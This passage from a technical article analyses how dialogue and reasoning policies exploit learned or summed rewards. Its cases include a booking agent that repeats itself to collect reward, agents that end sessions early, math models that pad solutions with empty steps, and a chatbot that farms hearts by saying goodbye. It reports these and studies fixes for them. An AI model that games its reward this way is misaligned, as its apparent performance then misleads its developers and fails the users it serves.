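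The 17.3 points are harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The learned reward includes the bonus for variety, and it uses the human transcripts throughout training, while the PPO policy was trained on them only during the initial imitation.

How the estimator learns also seems to matter. ALDM and the end-reward version of GDPL both give one reward per session, yet they are 15.2 points apart. ALDM's discriminator learns from whole sessions, and the training set has about 8,500 of them, while GDPL's learns from single replies, which Li and colleagues count at 56,700. Fu and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulated robots, where a discriminator trained on whole sequences overfitted easily and guided the policy poorly.

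GDPL's advantage over PPO grows as the task gets longer. When the user's goal involved one domain, PPO succeeded 89.4% of the time and GDPL 93.9%. With three domains, PPO fell to 27.8% and GDPL only to 74.1%. This is expected from the credit-assignment argument, because in a longer session the final outcome must be attributed to more turns. In one sample session, the PPO agent kept replying with a hotel's name when the user asked which area the hotel was in. The hand-written reward for each of those turns was −1, the same as a correct answer would have received.

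Policies can exploit hand-written rewards too. GP-MBCM, another system trained on the same hand-written reward, averaged only 3.0 turns and succeeded in 28.9% of sessions. Takanobu and colleagues explain that it crammed many acts into each reply to avoid the per-turn penalty.

### How strong the evidence is

Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison with five runs per method, and GDPL averaged 81.7% to PPO's 57.4%. But the same policy network reached 57.2% by imitation alone, so GDPL's lead was mostly over a baseline that had barely improved during reinforcement learning with the hand-written reward. Li and colleagues then gave the imitation network a separate output layer for each of the 166 acts. On this corpus, that network reached 86.3% without a learned reward or a simulator, at least matching GDPL. Adding an adversarial reward to it brought only 1.1 points more.

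Training for too long can also harm the policy. When Shimoyama and colleagues ran the original GDPL code with five random seeds, success peaked at about the tenth epoch and then declined. The policy increasingly told users that nothing matched their request, an act that makes the simulator end the session immediately. Removing human sessions containing that act from the training data fixed the problem. They call it mode collapse, a known failure of adversarial training in which the policy settles on a few outputs. It might also count as reward exploitation, but they don't report whether the estimator's score rose while success fell. *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* (2020) had already warned of such collapses and proposed finishing the reward estimator before training the policy.

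GDPL has a higher success rate than people, 86.5% against 75.0%, but the comparison favours the agent. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that the people playing tourists sometimes forgot to ask for items on their task sheet. If a tourist never asked for the postcode and the clerk never gave it, the session counted as a failure. The simulator follows its goal by rule, so it is less likely to omit a request. On matching the user's constraints, where forgetting matters less, people scored 95.3% and the agent 83.9%.

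The result also depends on the simulator. With a second simulator, a neural network trained on the transcripts, GDPL succeeded in only 19.7% of sessions, PPO in 18.3% and ALDM in 16.4%. If that test also used 1,000 sessions, the 1.4-point difference between GDPL and PPO is smaller than its standard error. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the simulator, which often gave unreasonable responses. That is plausible, but GDPL has still shown a clear advantage only with the rule-based simulator.

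Human judges preferred GDPL too. Three crowdworkers read each pair of sessions with the same goal, one from GDPL and one from another method, and said which had gone better. On task success, GDPL won 59 of 100 pairs against PPO, drew 31 and lost 10. This is useful evidence that the automatic success measure reflects something people also recognise as success. But the judges read simulated sessions that a program had turned into English with fixed templates, and none of them talked to the agent.

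A follow-up paper, *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), put GDPL into a complete text system, with components to interpret the user's sentences and pick sentences for the replies. The system succeeded in 54.1% of simulated sessions with GDPL choosing the acts, and in 80.9% with a hand-written policy. Misread messages probably account for some of GDPL's drop, but the hand-written policy had to handle them too. The follow-up also tested five systems with real people, though not the one with GDPL. The hand-written policy's success rate fell to 62% in those tests, so simulated success rates are probably too high for these systems in general.

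### What the learned scores track

The learned return is higher on average for successful sessions than for failed ones, even though the estimator never received a success label. GDPL's 865 successful test sessions had a mean return of 11.18, and its 135 failures had a mean of −71.62.

Still, all 1,000 sessions came from the policy that had trained alongside the estimator. The test doesn't show how the estimator would score a different policy, or this one after further training, which are the cases that matter for exploitation. The averages also don't show how often a failed session outscores a successful one. Length may account for part of the gap, since most long sessions failed and a steady −2 per turn adds up to about −66 over 40 turns, even with discounting.

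In one successful session, the agent booked a restaurant and found a train over eight turns, which received these rewards: −0.94, −0.91, −0.39, −0.33, −0.18, 0.25, 1.1 and 1.4. They add up to zero, far below the average for a success. Takanobu and colleagues take the steady rise as a sign that the reward reflects the state of the dialogue. It does seem to reflect the state, but credit assignment needs a measure of how good each reply was. The first reply correctly reported three matching restaurants but got the lowest score, and the goodbye got the highest. A goodbye predicts success without causing it, much as giving contact details did in the Cambridge calls. PPO's baseline can limit the harm by subtracting the part of the rise that is predictable from the state.

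Liu and Lane noticed another problem with rewarding their system for resembling people. A policy may handle a conversation well but in a way unlike the examples, and the discriminator then gives it a low score. They reduced the problem by adding dialogues that users had rated well to the set of good examples.

### When a language model writes the replies

The policy is now usually a language model that writes the reply itself, so its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than choices from a list of 166 acts. *SocialRL* (2026) trains models for social conversation. Its state consists of the scenario, the agent's private goal, information about both speakers and the text so far. The model receives one reward for each finished utterance and none for individual tokens. Rewards are still assigned per turn, but a reward estimator must now score free text.

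Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, trained one language model on MultiWOZ to write the record of the user's requirements, then the dialogue act, then the reply. The model's reward rises as its output includes more of the correct details, which a program checks against human annotations. This removes the learned estimator and its errors but requires annotations for every turn. The method also treats each turn as a separate episode, so the policy gets no credit for a reply's benefits in later turns.

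Researchers now also use the adversarial method for distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a discriminator to tell the teacher's replies from the student's and used it as the student's reward model. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that such a discriminator's reward depends on which of the student's replies it was trained against. GDPL's estimator has the same dependence, which is a further reason not to assume its scores would hold for another policy.

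Li and colleagues' question, whether good imitation makes the learned reward unnecessary, is still open for language models. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compares training on a judge model's reward with training that makes the real human reply more probable, and argues that the second avoids the risk of reward hacking. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) found that a learned reward can still improve a model after imitation. Their discriminator uses only eight features of a reply, including its length and a judge model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and they refit it as the policy changes. A small model trained by imitation beat its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%, while training the imitation model to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness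 ratings directly lowered it to 73.8%. Although the paper's title refers to imitating humans, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, and the reward covers single replies, not whole sessions.

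## How the booking agent repeated itself to collect reward

GDPL trains its estimator to score human replies higher and the policy's replies lower. Shimoyama and colleagues removed the adversarial term, which lowers the policy's scores, to find out what it contributed. In their example of what can go wrong without it, a user needs a particular restaurant. The agent confirms that the restaurant exists and offers to book it. The user says they are looking for details on it, and the agent asks whether they would like to try it. The user asks for details again, the agent again asks whether they would like to try it, and the conversation gets no further.

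They call a session a loop dialogue if the same state and the same action occur together at two different turns, that is, if for some turn *t* and some *n* > 0

$$(s_t, a_t) = (s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})$$

The loop depends on the state repeating as well as the reply. In the restaurant example, the state does not change from the third turn on, so the policy gets the same input at the tenth repetition as at the first and is just as likely to give the same reply.

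### Why long sessions earned more

Without the adversarial term, training only maximises the estimator's average score on state-reply pairs from human dialogues. This objective never lowers a score, so Shimoyama and colleagues expect all such pairs to get similar, high, positive scores. Replies that no person gave may well score highly too, because the training data contain no examples of bad replies.

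Clerks often suggest a restaurant to someone who has asked about it, so the suggestion scores well, and it keeps scoring well each time the agent repeats it. The policy's return is the discounted sum of these scores. Suppose each reply earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Finishing the booking in 8 turns, or looping until the 40-turn limit, then earns

$$\frac{1-0.99^{8}}{1-0.99} = 7.7 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1-0.99^{40}}{1-0.99} = 33.1$$

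The agent collects four times as much reward by never making the booking as by making it. A success bonus given on the eighth turn would have to exceed 27 points to make finishing the better choice, and GDPL has no such bonus. Its reward for variety, −log π, slightly increases the incentive to keep talking. Since π is a probability and never above 1, this term is never negative, so an extra turn can't lower its total.

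Researchers who train agents to imitate experts in simulated worlds had already encountered this problem. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an agent that earns a fixed reward for each expert move and nothing for any other. It can copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate between a wrong move and a right one, without ever finishing. They show that this earns more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and most training uses a value close to 1. If every reward is negative, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

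### Training with and without the adversarial term

Shimoyama and colleagues compared the original GDPL, GDPL without the adversarial term, and their own agent. All three first learned to imitate the human replies, then trained against the rule-based simulator for 50 epochs of about 1,024 dialogue turns each. After each epoch, every agent held 1,000 test dialogues. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

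Loop dialogues became more common and the average session got longer as training went on without the adversarial term. Both measures fell when the term was included. The looping agent also succeeded less often than the other two.

The reward is the likely cause of the looping, since the agent started out imitating people and looped more as training continued. But Shimoyama and colleagues don't report how the learned return changed over training, so this explanation relies on their analysis of the objectives. The comparison also changes two things at once, because removing the adversarial term took away the estimator's bad examples and left the estimator fixed while the policy learned.

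To see how the term suppresses loops, it helps to write the estimator's full objective as a sum over pairs of state and reply:

$$\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,\big[\,p_{\text{human}}(s,a) - p_{\pi}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose that suggesting the same restaurant again in the same state makes up 0.1% of the human pairs and 20% of the policy's. The bracket is then −0.199, so training lowers that pair's score for as long as the policy overuses it. Once the score reaches −1, a 40-turn loop of that pair returns −33.1, so the policy does better by leaving the loop. The estimator needs no rule about repetition, and it can also correct habits the developers never thought of.

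The scores must be able to go below zero. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give an example with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while the policy goes back to the first state once before finishing. They calculate that an estimator that can't give negative scores, if trained fully against this policy, would give the backward move about 0, the forward move 0.3 and the final move 0.477. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour returns 1.06 and the direct route 0.77, so the reward favors keeping the detour. GDPL's scores have no lower limit, so its adversarial term can penalize a loop.

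### Ending the session with "no offer"

After about ten epochs, the adversarially trained agent developed the opposite habit and used "no offer" more and more, as described in the previous section. Each "no offer" ended the session before the simulated user could finish asking questions or making bookings. A real tourist could drop a requirement and carry on. Neither agent with a fixed estimator ended sessions this way.

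If Shimoyama and colleagues are right that this was mode collapse, the policy had come to choose "no offer" in place of other acts, such as making a reservation when one was available.

Another possibility is that the estimator's scores had become mostly negative, so that short sessions lost the least. If each turn scores −1, an eight-turn booking returns −7.7, while a session that ends on the second turn returns only −2.0. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this happening early in adversarial training with a reward of the same form as GDPL's. The estimator easily detects an untrained policy's replies and gives them low scores, so the agent learns to finish early. Jena and colleagues found that agents with always-negative scores settled on poor policies in small grid worlds where an episode can end without the task being done. In one of these worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode,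 but only the red door counts as success.

Removing the human "no offer" sessions from the training data fixed the problem, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Without human examples of the act, the estimator is trained on it only in the policy's sessions and scores it low, which would also penalize leaving early. The decline began after ten epochs rather than at the start, which is some evidence for mode collapse. Takanobu and colleagues' successful sessions also had a positive average return, so finishing should have earned reward. Comparing the learned returns of "no offer" sessions and completed ones at the time of the decline would help settle the question.

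### A fixed estimator with a penalty for repeats

For their own agent, Shimoyama and colleagues trained the estimator first and then left it unchanged. It learned to tell human pairs of state and reply from random ones, with ten random pairs for every human pair, so it had bad examples that did not depend on the policy. The policy then trained on this reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \begin{cases} -L & \text{if the pair repeats in a loop} \\ \log p(s,a) - f_{\min} - \log \pi(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

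Here *p* is the estimated probability of the pair in human dialogue, and *f*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest score among 1,000 random pairs. Subtracting *f*<sub>min</sub> is meant to make the ordinary rewards positive, so that the policy gains nothing by cutting sessions short. But positive rewards bring back the incentive to loop, which the penalty *L* has to counter. With *L* set to 30,000, the other rewards would have to average about 900 per turn over a full 40-turn session to make up for a single repeat.

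As training went on, this agent looped less often and its sessions became shorter. It succeeded more often than GDPL and did not decline as GDPL did.

The penalty blocks only the exploit its designers already knew about. Any new pair still earns a positive reward, so a policy could prolong a session by giving the address, postcode and phone number in separate turns. The falling session length suggests that the agent did not do this within 50 epochs. The penalty may also apply to a good reply, such as repeating a phone number when the user asks for it again and the state has not changed.

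Repeats are easy to detect here because the states and replies are coded, but a language model can say the same thing in new words. Dupty and Guo (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, report that agents built on language models still get trapped in loops of actions. They penalise an action when the observation that follows it duplicates one already in the agent's memory. This can catch a reworded action that produces no new observation, though it too targets one kind of failure.

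### Frozen and co-trained estimators

*Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* had already proposed freezing the estimator after training it on more realistic bad examples than random pairs. A second network, the generator, learns to turn random noise into pairs of state and reply that look human, and the estimator learns to tell them from real ones. The estimator's bad examples also include human states paired with the wrong reply and generated pairs from earlier in training. The generator is then discarded, and the estimator stays fixed while the policy learns.

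The policy's reward is the usual hand-written one plus log *D*, where *D* is the estimated probability that the pair is human. Log *D* is 0 when *D* is 100%, −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%, so it is never positive. The hand-written part subtracts another point per turn, so every extra turn lowers the total reward and the policy gains nothing by looping. The reward also discourages ending early, because failure loses 40 points and success earns 80. However, this protection requires a simulator with access to the user's goal, and a purely learned reward was supposed to remove that requirement.

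The best agent succeeded in 98.5% of sessions and took 11.0 turns on average. With the hand-written reward alone, the same learning method reached 87.0% and took 15.0 turns. Both results are averages over eight runs. Two agents whose estimators trained alongside the policy, one of them using GDPL's method, levelled off at about 81%.

The gap between 98.5% and 81% is weak evidence about the effect of freezing, because the co-trained agents used a different learning method (PPO) and lacked the hand-written reward. PPO with only the hand-written reward reached about 87%, so that reward could account for much of the gap. The gain from 87.0% to 98.5% is better evidence that the frozen estimator helped.

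Freezing the estimator also gives developers a fixed scale for comparing policies. Its score rose even for the policy trained only on the hand-written reward, which suggests that the score reflects something about good dialogue in general. But if a policy finds a bad reply that a frozen estimator overrates, that reply's score stays high for the rest of training. A co-trained estimator can lower the reply's score in the next round, but the policy then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

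### Why shaping rewards can't be farmed around a loop

Potential-based shaping gives feedback at every turn without rewarding loops, because the changes in potential cancel. Klassen compares it with a plain bonus, using a simulated cyclist who has to move right along a row of states to a goal with a reward of 100. Each move before the goal has a reward of −1. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move to the right raises the reward for that move to 2, while a move to the left still gives −1. Going right and back again therefore earns 1 point, and without discounting the cyclist can repeat this indefinitely to collect more reward.

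If the states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and we add the change in potential to each reward, a move to the right still earns 2, but a move to the left now earns −4. Going right and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the bonus.

With discounting, a single repeat can earn a small positive shaping reward. Suppose a conversation is stuck in a state with a potential of −4 and the discount factor is 0.99. Each repeat earns 0.99 × (−4) − (−4), or 0.04. If the final potential is zero, leaving the state at once earns 4 in shaping rewards. Staying for *N* turns earns 4(1 − 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>) and then leaving earns 4 × 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>, so the total is still 4.

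In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested both kinds of bonus on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner. An agent that received a plain bonus for moving right or down got worse with practice, because it learned to repeat a cycle that collected the bonus instead of heading for the goal. When they converted the same bonus into differences of potential, the agent learned faster than one with no bonus. In a second task, the plain bonus did less damage because the aim was to balance a pole for as long as possible.

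GDPL's estimator contains shaping terms of this form, but they could not prevent the restaurant loop because they contribute only −0.01*h* per turn while the state stays the same. Unless *h* is very large, the loop's reward comes from *g*, the part of the estimator meant to represent what people want.

### The same problem in mathematical reasoning

Language models that solve mathematics problems in steps can learn from a process reward model, which scores each step for correctness. The steps correspond to dialogue turns, and adding up their scores creates the same incentive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on the sum of these scores plus a reward for correct answers. The model learned to write long strings of empty steps. One solution opened with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored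 0.98, and continued with steps containing a single word or an emoji. Its return was 146. After one pass through the training data, the model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. Training with the correct-answer reward alone gave 30.6%.

A fixed penalty per step did not reliably solve the problem. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that an artificial solution padded with repetition could still score higher than the correct one. Two other changes worked better. One subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so that no step can add to the return. The other rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, and these differences telescope when summed, much as potentials do. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%, only slightly better than with the correct-answer reward alone.

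Some developers limit the total reward instead. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 0.1 for each valid use of a tool, up to a maximum of 1, to discourage meaningless repeats. An agent can still gain reward by making unnecessary calls until it reaches ten. If the scores are averaged, longer dialogues no longer earn more automatically, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a policy trained on the average score of its replies still exploited the reward model in other ways.

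*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. The table compares the two methods on an invented solution with one error, without discounting.

| Step | Score | Return as a sum | Return as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
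| Recalls a formula | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Applies it wrongly | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Continues from the wrong result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The sum rewards the planning even though the solution fails. Ten more planning steps at 0.8 would raise the total by 8 and leave the minimum unchanged. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the sum learned to discuss a problem without solving it. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 one model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. The same model reached 49.3% when trained on the minimum.

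At about step 270, however, the model trained on the minimum also began to exploit the estimator. The estimator's score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the model eventually replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it doesn't penalise a polite remark for being the whole answer. Using the minimum may have contributed, because a reply with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Like the booking agent with its "no offer", the model was rewarded for stopping before it had done the work.

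Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. In another run that also checked final answers but doubled the step scores, long and repetitive solutions that happened to reach the right answer caused training to collapse within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

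## Open-domain chatbots trained on signs of user approval

An open-domain chatbot can talk about anything and has no set task, such as making a booking or answering a question correctly, so its developers have no measure of task success to train on. They can ask users for ratings, but users rarely give them. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) instead computed rewards from the conversation itself, mostly from how the user reacted.

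The researchers first put online more than 40 chatbots that had learned by imitating film dialogue and Reddit threads. People's chats with these bots produced 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. The new policies learned only from these stored pairs, so that the researchers could check a policy's behaviour before anyone talked to it.

### Seven rewards

| Reward | How the program computes it | Learned or counted |
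|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | A network trained on Twitter posts predicts which of 64 emojis fit the user's message, and hand-set weights turn the prediction into one number | Learned |
| Sentiment transition | Whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one | Learned, plus a rule |
| Semantic similarity | How close the reply is in meaning to the user's message, according to a sentence-embedding network | Learned |
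| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's message | Counted |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's message | Counted |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, discounted for replies further from the end | Counted |
| Questions | 0.5 if the chatbot's reply has a question word, and 0.5 if it has a question mark | Counted |

The total reward is a weighted sum, with weights from 0.12 to 0.16. Even an accurate count can be a poor measure of enjoyment, since a user may write a long message to complain. Jaques and colleagues noted in advance that the question reward was easy to exploit because the chatbot can earn it regardless of what the user does.

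Researchers still use rewards of this kind. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a system that samples several replies to the same message, gets a simulated user's next emotion for each reply, and scores that emotion +1, 0 or −1. Each reply's reward depends on how its score compares with those of the other replies.

### Why stored conversations lead to overrated replies

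The chatbot writes a reply one token at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000. It learns by Q-learning, which trains a network *Q* to predict the return from choosing token *a* in state *s*. The training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next choice:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The rewards in the stored data come from real users' behavior. But the maximum is taken over all 20,000 tokens, and the stored conversation contains only one of them at any point, so the network has to estimate the others from similar cases. Its estimates are worst for replies unlike anything in the data, and the maximum selects the most inflated one.

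Suppose every next token is really worth 0, and each of the 20,000 estimates has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate will be about 4. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.5, so this adds about 2 to the target, and the inflated value feeds into the estimates for earlier tokens.

A policy that talks to people while it learns can correct its estimate of an overrated reply, because it tries the reply and sees the user react badly. A policy learning from stored data never gets that reaction, so its estimate stays high.

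As a partial remedy, the researchers computed the next value five times, each time with different random parts of the network switched off, and kept the lowest result. The five results tend to differ most where data are scarce, so this method lowers the doubtful estimates most. On its own, it did not improve people's overall ratings in 2019.

### KL-control

The main remedy was to penalise replies that the original chatbot would have been unlikely to give. The original chatbot is the prior, π<sub>0</sub>, and the method, KL-control, changes the reward to

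$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

If the policy gives a reply ten times as often as the prior did, the penalty is β ln 10, or about 2.3β. The average of log(π/π<sub>0</sub>) over the policy's own choices is the KL divergence from the prior. Subtracting the penalty adds two terms to the reward, each scaled by β. The first, −log π, is GDPL's bonus for variety, and the second, log π<sub>0</sub>, favours replies that were already likely under the prior.

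The best policy under this reward has a simple formula. For a single choice, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\Big[r(a) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big]$$

Define a new policy by multiplying the prior by the exponential of the reward, and dividing by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

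Taking logarithms gives *r*(*a*) = β ln(π\*(*a*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*a*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this into *J* cancels the prior and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

*Z* does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states. In a conversation, a reply's score has to include the value of what follows it.

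Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a prior belief about what to say, using the reward as evidence. They also point out that the penalty would be useful even if the reward were perfect, because it keeps the chatbot's replies varied.

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward the policy needs to justify moving away from the prior. Suppose a user says they have just come back from a trip, and the chatbot has three possible replies. The estimator scores the first two accurately but badly overrates the third.

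| Reply | True reward | Estimated reward | Prior | No penalty | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where they went | 2 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 2.4% | 52.2% | 42.4% |
| Says "I see" | 1 | 1 | 59.99% | 0% | 0.5% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Garbled question | 0 | 8 | 0.01% | 100% | 97.1% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| **Average true reward** | | | 1.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 1.42 |

Without a penalty, the policy always chooses the garbled question. At β = 2 it almost never does, and it improves on the prior by asking about the trip more often. At β = 0.5 the penalty is too weak, and at β = 10 the policy hardly learns anything.

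The protection depends on how rare the bad reply was under the prior. The garbled question is 4,000 times rarer than the good one, so at β = 2 its reward must be 2 ln 4,000, or 16.6 points, higher for it to become as likely. If both had been equally likely under the prior, any higher reward would have made the garbled question the more likely reply.

### What people thought of the chatbots

Ninety paid workers had conversations of at least three turns with the chatbots and gave 718 sets of ratings for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Each scale had seven points, so totals could range from 5 to 35.

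The policy trained without the penalty asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit. It answered a greeting with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting. how do you work for you". The questions came from the reward, but the long replies probably came from inflated value estimates, because none of the seven rewards depends directly on the length of the chatbot's own reply. With KL-control, the chatbot answered the same greeting with "i'm not sure, but i'm glad to see you", which is understandable English but hardly answers the question.

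Jaques and colleagues conclude that trivially exploiting the rewards can make performance worse. They note in a footnote that KL-control got better reactions from users than the prior did, but no better quality ratings. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a larger follow-up, gives the numbers for the prior. The study used 45,179 stored pairs, and 80 workers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns.

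| Chatbot | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 | User reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before reinforcement learning | not given | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL-control | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL-control | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

Ψ-learning replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with a smoother function that inflates estimates less. The last column combines the rewards that depend on the user's behaviour, in standard deviations from the average. (The five average ratings behind the 11.91 add up to only 10.92, so the 2019 gain from KL-control may be a point larger than the table shows.)

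KL-control beat unpenalised Q-learning in both studies, and the differences between the two groups of methods were statistically significant. In the 2020 study, however, the prior, which is the chatbot that training started from, beat every other method. Q-learning with KL-control scored 3.9 points lower than the prior, about three standard errors, even though users reacted more positively to it. The penalty therefore did not prevent reward exploitation, since the reward rose while quality fell.

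Diversity fell most, from 4.05 for the prior to 2.65 and 2.30 with KL-control. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the policies settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in a small dataset. They acknowledge that their rewards don't fully capture what makes a good conversation.

Both studies also trained chatbots on one reward at a time, always with KL-control. In the 2019 study, the chatbot trained on user sentiment had the highest total, 15.40, and the one trained on semantic similarity had the lowest, 12.43. The chatbot trained on the question reward came second with 14.71, so this reward did little harm with the KL penalty, although it had produced nonsense without it. Training on users' upvotes and downvotes gave 13.00, and the researchers argued that users' reactions are a better training signal because votes are so rare.

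That ranking didn't hold in 2020, when a reward for avoiding repetition scored highest, at 15.48, while votes scored 14.53 and user sentiment 14.40. Each total had a margin of about 2 points, so most of these differences could be chance. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also reported mixed results. Training on the content of users' follow-up messages helped a language model with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

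### Exploits that stay close to the prior

KL-control removes gibberish well because the prior almost never produces it, but it is much weaker against a fluent habit that the prior already has. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on a model that predicts whether a user will react to a reply with a heart. Users often give hearts at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, but its score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some chats it said goodbye at every turn.

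Their training included a KL penalty. But raising a phrase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies can increase the KL divergence by as little as 0.02 nats, so a penalty on the average divergence barely discourages it.

A chatbot's messages depend on which user reaction its developers choose to reward. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that optimising for whether the user replied produced the largest share of controversial messages, possibly because such messages provoked people into answering. Optimising for a combination of joy and length cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

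Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found similar side effects with a mental-health chatbot. Their estimator predicts up to 39 aspects of a user's later behaviour after each reply. In simulated conversations, they generated four replies per turn and kept the one with the highest predicted value. Selecting for user agreement raised agreement by 8.6 percentage points but shortened users' messages by 2.4 words. Signs of distress also fell, which the researchers attributed to users disclosing less. Selecting for long user messages had the opposite effect and drew out more distress and rumination.

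A weighted mix of 26 signals avoided both problems. A policy trained on it increased the share of real users who came back the next day by 2.15 percentage points. But training on the same mix with a different method, which also tied the policy to the original model, produced a policy whose replies were a repeated filler token. This policy still scored 7 points above the baseline on the model used to predict whether users would return.

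### When a small divergence allows a huge score

Even for rare replies, KL-control has a theoretical limit. The penalty for making a rare reply common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so it fails if the estimator's errors grow faster than that. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for heavy-tailed errors. An error *X* is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

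$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

If the scores of the prior's replies are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both. To construct it, take all replies that score above a threshold *t* and raise their combined probability to *c*/*t*. This adds at least about *c* to the average score. The divergence is roughly

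$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

The table shows what it takes to raise the average score by 10 points. Under the prior, the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed case and *e*<sup>−*t*</sup> in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold *t* | New share of replies above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

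In the bottom row, 99,999 replies in 100,000 come from the ordinary range and are as good as they were before training. The whole gain in score comes from the one remaining reply, which is greatly overrated, and the gain doesn't benefit users. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They proved only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on how it proceeds, and they think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would keep growing.

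They also proved that the penalty works under some conditions. Suppose the score is the sum of the true reward and an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the true reward of the best policy rises without limit as β falls towards zero.

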